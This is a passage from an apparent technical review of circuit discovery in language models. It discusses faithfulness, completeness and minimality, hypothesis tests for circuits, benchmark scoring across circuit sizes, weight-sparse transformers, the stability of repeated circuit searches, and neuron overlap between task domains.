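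A good score on one prompt is also weak evidence that a circuit is faithful, because the circuit can compute a very different function from the model and happen to match it on that prompt (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, 2026). Adding edges to such a circuit might lower its score on that prompt while bringing it closer to the model overall.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues wanted a circuit to be complete and minimal as well as faithful. A *complete* circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, including backup components. A *minimal* circuit contains nothing irrelevant.

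Let $F(S)$ be the task metric when only the nodes in $S$ work normally. A circuit $C$ in a model $M$ is complete if

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every set $K$ of nodes in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model have to respond in the same way to the same damage. The circuit is minimal if, for every node $v$ in it, there is some set $K$ of other circuit nodes for which

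$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$$

is large.

The three-node network from the introduction shows why sufficiency does not establish either property. Its verb score is max(P, Q), and R does not affect the choice of verb.

| Verb circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| {P} | Yes | No | Yes |
| {P, R} | Yes | No | No |
| {P, Q} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {P, Q, R} | Yes | Yes | No |

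All four circuits are perfectly faithful. But removing P reduces the verb score of the circuit {P} to 0, while the full network still scores 1 because Q takes over. A sufficiency test can't detect this difference because it compares the circuit with the model only when $K$ is empty.

The definition of minimality includes the set $K$ to account for backups. In {P, Q}, removing either node alone changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary in a test that removes one node at a time. But removing P after Q lowers the score from 1 to 0.

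Researchers can rarely check every subset $K$. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls completeness computationally intractable. Many researchers instead ablate the whole circuit once and measure how much performance remains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this "completeness", although the test measures necessity.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, turn the same test into a score they call *kill*:

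$$\text{Kill} = \frac{b - \bar{m}}{b - b'},$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the metric with only the circuit ablated. If every component made a separate, additive contribution, kill would always equal the normalised faithfulness score. With backups the two can differ. In the three-node network, {P} has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill of 0.

A search method can do well on one of these scores and less well on the other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution on 15 combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner did better on kill in 12 of them, and Matryoshka Attribution did better on faithfulness in eight. They attribute this to the fact that JuntaLearner patches the circuit during training, while Matryoshka Attribution patches everything else.

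Necessity doesn't imply sufficiency either. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that corrupting the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in four models, although the circuits sufficient for the task were often large. If an answer depends on the sum of two parts, and losing either one changes it, then each part is necessary but neither is sufficient alone.

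Adding components until a circuit fully accounts for the behaviour can make the circuit large. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), 79 attention heads kept about 60% of the model's margin between right and wrong labels. A set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, while a random set did far worse. The paper acknowledges that the result is not a sparse circuit.

### Statistical tests for circuits

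A faithfulness score of 0.8 means little without something to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed three strict tests and applied them to six published circuits.

The *equivalence* test measures how often the circuit gets a higher task score than the model. If the two were equivalent, the circuit should score higher about half the time, and it fails if there is clear evidence that this share is outside 40–60%. The test doesn't account for the size of the difference, so a circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above it on half of the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass.

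The *independence* test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores still vary with the full model's scores from prompt to prompt. The researchers shuffle the full model's scores among the prompts many times and compare the real pairing with the shuffled ones. If the real pairing shows clearly more dependence, the circuit fails the test because some information about the task remains outside it.

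The *minimality* test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. To measure how much the score changes when they remove an edge that does nothing useful, Shi and colleagues added a random path from input to output to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the change. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times. A circuit fails if the effect of removing at least one of its own edges clearly does not exceed 90% of these changes, after a correction for testing many edges.

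Two of the six circuits come from the compiled Tracr models described earlier, and the other four from trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion, compiled | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Sequence reversal, compiled | Passed | Passed | Passed |
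| Induction, two-layer model | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Python documentation, four-layer model | Failed | Failed | Reported both ways |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The paper's main results list the Python documentation circuit as passing the minimality test, but according to the appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits passed, and fewer than half of the documentation circuit's edges were significant.

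None of the four circuits from trained models came close to equivalence. The IOI circuit outperformed GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts, and the others outperformed their models on 3–10%. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no clear violation, so both are easier to pass with too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss real violations.

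The minimality test removes edges one at a time, so it would flag both members of a redundant pair. The IOI circuit includes backup heads by design, so failing the test doesn't prove that all its flagged edges are irrelevant. But Shi and colleagues also removed edges cumulatively, starting with the least important, and could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit and half of the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. This is stronger evidence that the circuits contain edges that aren't needed for sufficiency.

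Two looser tests compare a circuit with 100 random circuits. To build a random circuit, Shi and colleagues took random walks through the model from input to output and combined the paths until they had enough edges. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than most random circuits, even when the random ones contained 90% of the model. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a large random circuit can fail if it lacks a few essential edges. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all of a given set of 50 edges only 0.5% of the time.

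In the other test, a circuit passes if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random ones came from the rest of the model, but the Python documentation circuit failed when the random ones could include any edge. When patching with corrupted prompts, corrupting the whole model oddly did less damage than corrupting only the circuit for IOI and Greater-Than. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

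Beating random circuits of the same size may be an easy test to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits beat every one of 100 random edge sets, so the test didn't distinguish between them.

### Scoring a method at many circuit sizes

All these tests apply to one circuit, so the results depend on where its discoverers put the cutoff. Mueller and colleagues wanted the MIB benchmark to compare search methods without that dependence. They use each method to build circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges, then plot the normalised faithfulness score against circuit size. If $f(C_k)$ is the score of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two summary scores are

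$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and is higher for circuits that perform the task strongly. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1. It increases when a circuit is weaker or stronger than the model, so 0 is best. The benchmark estimates both areas by joining the ten points with straight lines.

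A researcher can no longer make a method look good by choosing its best circuit size. But the scores still depend on how much weight each size gets. The straight-line rule produces the following weights.

| Circuit size | Weight in the total area |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% of edges (five sizes) | 3.4% |
| 5% and 10% | 11.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

A method whose circuits score 0 at every size up to 2% of the edges and 1 at every size from 5% upwards would have a CMD of 0.034. EAP-IG's CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small is 0.03, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether its circuits of a few hundred edges work at all. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model would have a CMD of 0.75, the same as random scores got on that task.

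Vaidyanathan and colleagues criticise this weighting and propose a score that spaces circuit sizes logarithmically, so that going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 25% to 50%. The score also doesn't reward circuits for exceeding the model's performance. They compared two rankings of components for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovered the behaviour even in the smallest circuits, while the second recovered nothing until the circuit included about 1% of the components, and then exceeded the model's performance. The second ranking did better on both CPR and CMD, but the first did better on the logarithmic score, by 0.76 to 0.59.

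CPR and CMD can also rank methods differently. On twelve combinations from MIB, Matryoshka Attribution had a higher CPR than JuntaLearner, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues summed 1 − CMD (higher is better) over all twelve, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution 1.0.

The benchmark leaves other choices open, such as whether to rank edges by signed or absolute score. Mueller and colleagues measure circuit size by counting a node as all of its outgoing edges, so circuits made of nodes reach the size limit quickly. With integrated gradients on IOI in GPT-2 small, the CMD was 0.27 for nodes and 0.03 for edges. The benchmark fixes the ablation baseline and the task metric, which makes methods comparable but doesn't show that the results would hold with other baselines or metrics.

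### Models with mostly zero weights

When circuits in ordinary models are hard to isolate, researchers can train models that are easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

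"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" tested models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, it used training to choose which nodes to keep, and fixed every other node at its average activation over the training data. It then searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given task loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. At equal task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar overall ability. The sparse model's circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges.

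Gao and colleagues also showed that removing the circuits severely harmed performance, and they used one circuit to predict a failure. That circuit computes whether to close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high score under ablation, because the prediction was about the unpruned model on new inputs.

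However, task loss measures whether a circuit gives the right answer, not whether it does what the model does. A researcher repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories, and sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less so on a third. But the pruning method could also find circuits for a behaviour that the model didn't have. In a nonsense version of a pronoun task, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task.

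Circuits for real tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head attended to the earlier name to choose a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words, and the circuit succeeded only because its remaining nodes responded to little except names. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that responded to men's names in the full model but to women's names in the circuit.

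The circuits failed most clearly on new prompts. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match Leo. The researcher pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender works equally well. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun. Those circuits used the opposite-gender rule, which the full model couldn't have been relying on.

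These results don't directly refute the OpenAI circuits. The replication mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and the researcher later suggested that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. The model's final normalisation step, which rescales activations, may also have contributed to the results. A pruned model has weaker activations, so this step amplifies the few signals that remain. Freezing the scale at its original value made the circuits larger, and it improved performance on the same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

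In a reply, a researcher who works on splitting models into simpler parts reported similar problems with pruning. Pruning many nodes at once can select removals whose effects cancel, so the model still gives the right answer. The researcher proposed removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the circuit can't depend on one favorable combination of removals.

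Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect test. They wrote that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from any other input that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later supported a narrower claim, reporting that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models have understandable roles, far more than in a dense model. But a pruning method may still combine understandable weights differently from the way the model does. The replication left open whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits if the pruning method had to pass a stricter test of faithfulness.

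## Whether repeated searches return the same circuit

The faithfulness tests described so far evaluate one circuit at a time. A researcher who repeats the search with new prompts or slightly different settings may get a different circuit, and both may pass the tests. How this affects a claim of modularity depends on why the circuits differ.

### Four sources of variation

*Sampling noise* comes from using a limited number of prompts. Suppose two edges have average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, and their effects vary independently from prompt to prompt, each with a standard deviation of half its average. If a researcher averages over 100 prompts, the weaker edge will rank higher about 39% of the time. If the cutoff falls between them, which one enters the circuit depends largely on chance. With 10,000 prompts, the weaker edge ranks higher only about 0.2% of the time. An edge with an average effect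 of 0.5 would almost never outrank either one, even with 100 prompts, so sampling noise mainly affects edges near the cutoff.

*Approximation error* is the difference between the gradient estimate of an edge's effect and the effect measured by patching the edge. *Sensitivity to settings* means that changing the metric, baseline or cutoff changes the circuit found from the same prompts. *Non-identifiability* means that several circuits would satisfy the researcher's criteria even with unlimited prompts and exact scores.

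| Source | Do more prompts remove it? | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Yes | Repeat the search on other prompts |
| Approximation error | Only in part | Compare the scores with exact patching |
| Sensitivity to settings | No | Change one setting and keep the prompts |
| Non-identifiability | No | Look for another circuit that passes the same tests |

### How much the scores vary between prompts

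*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. It treats a circuit as a statistical estimate. Each edge has an average effect over all the prompts that could represent a task, and researchers estimate this average from a sample of those prompts before applying a cutoff.

For IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, they patched every edge exactly and recorded its effect on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. With that much variation, the weaker edge in the example above would rank ahead in about 44% of samples of 100 prompts.

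Méloux and colleagues conclude that an edge's importance is not a fixed property of the edge. Its importance does vary between prompts, but its average over a task can still be well defined. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts are enough to estimate the average to within about 5%. But even a small error can change which edges make the cutoff, because many have similar scores.

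### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating sampling noise, to measure how this affects whole circuits. From a dataset of *n* prompts, they drew *n* prompts at random with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times, ran EAP-IG on each new dataset and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They also measured each circuit's error, the share of prompts on which its output differs from the full model's.

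| Model | Task | Mean Jaccard overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IOI | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Subject-verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.75 |
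| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The average overlap was 0.561. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Of these eight combinations, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets that standard, and there EAP-IG's circuit is a single edge.

The Llama circuits for IOI and agreement disagreed with the full model on 66–80% of prompts, so they were poor circuits. Their instability shows that this search is unreliable at these settings, but it is little evidence about whether a good circuit for the same task would be stable.

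The circuits were also very small, with between 3 and 33 edges in a separate comparison of settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model. At that size, replacing a few edges changes the overlap a lot. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of 0.75, but the overlap drops to 0.4 if they share only four.

Sampling noise can't easily explain all of the variation either. When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets instead of resampling one, the average overlap rose to 0.790, even though fresh datasets should produce about as much sampling noise as bootstrap samples of the same size. The researchers suggest that individual edges vary with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But the circuit error for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B also fell, from 0.66 to 0.15, so the two experiments probably differed in more than how they drew their prompts.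 With paraphrased prompts, the average overlap was 0.799, excluding subject-verb agreement.

### Circuits from different settings

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and changed how they scored edges, how they combined scores across prompts (by sum or median), and whether they replaced activations with corrupted values or means. For each task, they compared seven circuits with the most typical one, which they call the median circuit. The table shows their results for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The numbers of shared edges can be calculated from the circuit sizes and overlaps. The highest possible overlap is the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's.

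| Settings | Edges | Edges shared with median circuit | Overlap | Highest possible overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, means (median circuit) | 28 | 28 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, corrupted values | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| Average of two gradients, sum, corrupted values | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| EAP, sum, corrupted values | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 0.821 | 0.20 |
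| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, means for each position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 0.848 | 0.41 |
| EAP-IG on activations, sum, corrupted values | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 0.607 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, median, corrupted values | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.357 | 0.20 |

Méloux and colleagues emphasise the lowest overlap, 0.086, and describe the two circuits as almost disjoint. A 10-edge circuit can't have an overlap above 0.357 with a 28-edge one, so the difference in size explains part of the low score. The rest is real disagreement, since only 3 of the 10 edges appear in the larger circuit. The overlap of 0.571 involves no disagreement about which edges matter most, because the 16-edge circuit lies entirely inside the 28-edge one.

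The most extreme case is IOI in the base Llama model, where one method returned 448 edges and the median circuit had 7. Their overlap was 0.016, the lowest in that comparison but the highest possible for those sizes, because all seven edges are in the larger circuit.

The nearly equal errors suggest that the circuits' few edges hardly affect the output, not that different circuits work equally well. The five Greater-Than circuits that Méloux and colleagues tested with corrupted values had between 10 and 23 edges, yet their errors and KL divergences match to two digits. The same is true of the five IOI circuits they tested this way in the same model, which had 3 to 12 edges and an error of 0.69. Working circuits with such different edges would probably differ at least slightly on these measures. The identical figures also suggest that a circuit with no edges would score about the same.

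The same circuit can also have different errors under different settings. For IOI in this model, two combinations of settings returned the same six edges, but the error was 0.69 with corrupted values and 0.82 with means computed separately for each token position.

In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also varied the corruption, adding random noise to the token embeddings at strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a strength of about 0.2. Stronger noise removes more information, which slightly changes what the search measures, so some of this sensitivity is expected even with a perfect search method.

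Agreement was far above chance in the largest comparison, which covered 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits. Four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and the most common, from a late MLP block to the output, appeared in 91.5%. About half of the 464 edges appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits. The circuits seem to share a fairly stable core, with a changing set of edges around it. Jaccard overlap doesn't capture this because it counts all edges equally, a limitation that Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

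### When more data would not help

Méloux and colleagues point out that high variation is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. Better estimates of the scores might remove much of the variation. To show that a circuit is non-identifiable, researchers have to find different circuits that meet the same criteria when the scores are known exactly.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 paper by the same group, reports 85 perfect circuits for XOR. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the researchers could test each circuit on all of them, which rules out sampling noise. They enumerated the circuits instead of estimating scores, so there was no approximation error or cutoff. No further data about XOR could single out one of the 85, because they all gave the right answer on every input.

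Both the choice of subgraph and the explanation of what it computes can be ambiguous. Researchers can find a circuit and then interpret it, or they can start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. In the 2025 paper, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the internal activity of the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

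However, whether more than one circuit qualifies depends on the criteria. In the three-node network from the introduction, {P} and {Q} are both faithful circuits for verbs, but only {P, Q} is faithful, complete and minimal. A stricter definition can therefore leave a single circuit, at least in simple cases, though researchers can rarely test completeness in a real model.

Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits suggest that alternative circuits also exist in a real language model. An ordinary repeated search may return the same circuit every time, even if others would work as well, because it makes close choices the same way on each run. They avoid this by penalizing the reuse of edges. The penalty brought the overlap close to chance, with 96 shared edges compared with about 46 expected for two random sets of the same sizes.

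This is strong evidence against uniqueness at the level of edges. But GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, so two circuits with over 1,000 edges each could use all the same components and connect them differently. The tests also show only that each circuit is sufficient, so one of them may be a combination of edges that GPT-2 small doesn't normally rely on, as happened with some pruned circuits in sparse models.

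### Different edges, same mechanism

Two faithful circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this by changing the inputs while keeping the task the same. Each prompt in its copying task contains five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again.

The researchers drew all the words in a prompt from one of four word-frequency bands or from a control mixture weighted by natural frequency. They generated three datasets for each of these five conditions and ran ACDC on each dataset in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The table shows the average overlap between two circuits in the same model.

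| Model | Same band, different datasets | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Most of the variation between circuits was unrelated to word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges found for a given frequency band appeared in all three searches. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude from this small difference that the models use special connections for rare words.

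This instability had almost no effect on performance. When the researchers tested a circuit on a different dataset from the same band, its accuracy was 99–102% of its accuracy on its own dataset. They also took the edges that the search had selected in only one of the five conditions, added them to a core of edges selected in all five, and measured the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Gain on the same condition | Gain on other conditions | Gain from random edges |
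|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 1.0 |

The supposedly specialised edges helped almost as much on other conditions as on their own. The random control shows that adding arbitrary edges doesn't produce this gain. It is more informative than the paper's comparison of whole circuits with random edge sets, because the edges in those random sets did not have to form connected paths, so many may have been useless.

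The core alone kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. An intersection discards interchangeable components, just as the intersection of {P} and {Q} in the three-node network is empty, so the lower figure doesn't mean that larger models have less in common across conditions. Keeping every edge selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models.

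They also compared the edges with an independent ranking by EAP-IG. Most of the edges selected for only one condition ranked below the cutoff for a circuit of the same size, while the core edges ranked well above it. This is consistent with the idea that small differences between datasets determine which borderline edges are selected.

To check that their test could detect specialisation, the researchers also built a task that requires two mechanisms. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. They trained ten small transformers on this task, and seven learned both rules. In six of the seven, removing attention heads from the later layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP blocks did the opposite. In these six models, ACDC's circuits for the two rules had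 an average overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on the same rule. This time, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

A smaller study of subject-verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, gave results like those for copying. The edges specific to one frequency band were 94–99% as helpful on other bands as on their own. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points.

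The transfer results are good evidence that low overlap is not enough to show separate mechanisms. The paper's argument from swapping internal states is weaker. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at the final token with the state from a second prompt in a different frequency band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The researchers take this as causal evidence that the representations are interchangeable. But they report the result for the layer where the swap worked best. In Pythia-410M, this was the last or second-to-last of 24 layers, depending on whether the count starts at zero or one. By that point the model may already have computed its answer. The swap shows that the answer has the same format across bands, but the model could still arrive at it in different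 ways.

The search was also limited by making one decision per edge for all token positions. If two bands use the same edge at different positions, their circuits will look the same and transfer perfectly. Position-by-position scores showed small but significant differences of this kind between bands.

When the researchers removed any one of the 75 circuits from the full model, accuracy at copying fell to zero or almost zero. If the model had a second, independent route for copying, that route should have kept working, so these circuits look like variations around a shared, necessary core. Chen and colleagues' two circuits might instead be separate routes to the same answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that researchers would have to ablate multiple circuits to establish that a model contains several independent pathways.

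### A search built for consistency

If circuits change with the choice of corrupted prompts, one option is to search without them. *Beyond Patching*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a spectral method that works from paraphrases instead. For each task, the method takes 100 prompts with five paraphrases each, and averages the five gradients for the model's weights to reduce the influence of wording.

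They then group the weights by layer and type, so that all attention heads in one layer form a block. Within each block, a singular value decomposition finds a small set of directions that accounts for at least 95% of the squared size of the gradients. The score of a component $u$ is

$$I(u) = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\bar{g}_i}{\|\bar{g}_i\|} \right\| \times \frac{\|U_u\|^2}{d_u},$$

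where $\bar{g}_i$ is the block's average gradient for prompt $i$, $N$ is the number of prompts, $U_u$ is the part of the shared directions that belongs to $u$, and $d_u$ is the number of weights in $u$.

The first factor measures whether the block matters in the same way across prompts. For two prompts, it is 1 if their gradients point the same way, about 0.71 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. The second factor measures how much of the block's shared directions runs through this component, adjusted so that large components don't score highly just because of their size.

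Some evidence suggests that paraphrases share a signal. If gradient signs were random, the average agreement among five paraphrases would be 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues measured between 0.54 and 0.76, depending on the task. On IOI, their method's top ten heads were all in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, as were EAP-IG's top ten.

These results support the method's premise more than its promise of consistent circuits. The main comparison measures how quickly each ranking finds components that matter, and a ranking can find them quickly without being more consistent from one search to the next. Circuits can also differ when their gradients agree, because small differences near the cutoff can change which components are included.

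The method also replaces one set of choices with another, since researchers must now choose the paraphrases, the 95% threshold and the grouping into blocks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of such choices needs more study. Dropping the corrupted prompt also changes what the method measures, because a gradient averaged over paraphrases may also pick up components that handle what all the prompts have in common.

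### Why a stable circuit can still be wrong

Some studies report much higher stability. The toolkit CircuitKIT includes a test that repeats a search on different samples of a task's prompts. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran EAP-IG in six models, using three samples of prompts for IOI and three for Greater-Than. The average overlap between the circuits was between 0.80 and 0.92 for every combination of model and task.

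These circuits consisted of heads and MLP blocks, though, and the setting kept about 70% of them. If two random circuits each contain a share $p$ of a model's components, they have $p^2$ of the components in common and $2p - p^2$ in either one, so their expected overlap is about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}.$$

For $p$ = 0.7, two random circuits would have an overlap of 0.54, and no two circuits of that size can have an overlap below 0.4. In Pythia-1.4B, where ACDC kept 2.8% of edges, random circuits would have an overlap of about 0.014. The observed overlap of 0.385 in that model is about 27 times higher, while CircuitKIT's results are less impressive than they look because chance alone would produce a high overlap.

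The same thing happens when we compare the components that the CircuitKIT circuits left out. If two circuits each keep 70% of the components and have an overlap of 0.80, their discarded components have an overlap of 0.59. If the circuits have an overlap of 0.92, their discarded components have an overlap of 0.82. A researcher could report the overlap of either the kept or the discarded components for the same pair of searches.

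Even stability well above chance shows only that a procedure gives repeatable results. For example, EAP may wrongly give a saturated edge a score of zero on every prompt, and more prompts would only make researchers more certain of that score. Breaking ties by index number can also produce agreement unrelated to the behaviour.

The published results also include circuits that were fairly stable but not very faithful. In Gemma-2-2B, the IOI circuits that Seth and colleagues found had an average overlap of 0.81, but a circuit recovered only 24% of the model's performance when they set everything outside it to zero. In Phi-2, the overlap was only slightly higher, at 0.88, and the circuit recovered all of the performance. The agreement circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B were among their more stable ones but had the highest error of all.

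Two methods can also score well while ranking different components highest. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Seth and colleagues compared EAP with CD-T, which splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model. CD-T's circuit recovered 89% of the model's performance when activations outside the circuit were replaced with corrupted values, and 100% when they were replaced with zeros. EAP's circuit recovered 100% and 88%, respectively. Nine of EAP's 15 highest-scoring components were attention heads from the standard account of IOI, but none of CD-T's top 15 were, and twelve of them were MLP blocks. Repeating either search on new prompts could show whether its ranking is stable, but not which ranking better describes how GPT-2 small does the task.

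Instability also does not show that a circuit is wrong. In the three-node network, a search that returned {P} half the time and {Q} the other half would have an average overlap of about 0.5, even though every circuit it found was perfectly faithful. A search that always returned {P} would have an overlap of 1, but its results would not show the researcher that Q can do the same job.

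## How overlap between tasks depends on the cutoff

Researchers usually test whether two tasks use the same parts of a model by listing the highest-scoring neurons for each task and counting how many appear on both lists. The result depends on the cutoff, which is the number of neurons on each list. Han and colleagues make one of the broadest claims so far that language models are modular. They published results at several cutoffs, so we can check how much their claim depends on the cutoff.

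### The argument for separate systems

Neuroscientists have found distinct brain networks for language, formal reasoning (such as mathematics and logic), physical reasoning (about objects) and social reasoning (about other people's minds). Han and colleagues tested whether training alone produces the same division in a language model. Of their 46 tasks, 8 test language, 20 formal reasoning, 9 physical reasoning and 9 social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different right answers. In one arithmetic pair, the model has to compute 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. In a physical pair, a flashlight points at charcoal or at a steel knife blade, and the model has to say whether the surface absorbs or reflects the light. In a social pair, Ali wins or loses a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels.

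The six models come from four families and have 24 to 123 billion parameters. A task counted for a model only if the model answered both prompts correctly in at least 60% of pairs. Guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs.

The researchers used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer, then summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task. They ranked the neurons with positive scores, which support the right answer, and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 0.1% of the model's MLP neurons. That came to 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

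Two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. The within-domain average was 3.5 to 5.9 times the cross-domain average, depending on the model. A clustering algorithm given the overlaps without the domain labels produced four groups that closely matched the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The pairs of tasks that overlapped most were largely the same across models.

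Ablation gave similar results. The researchers ablated one task's top neurons by setting them to their values on another task's corrupted prompts, then measured accuracy on that other task. As mentioned in the introduction, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points within a domain and 2.5 across domains. Language neurons were the most selective. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains.

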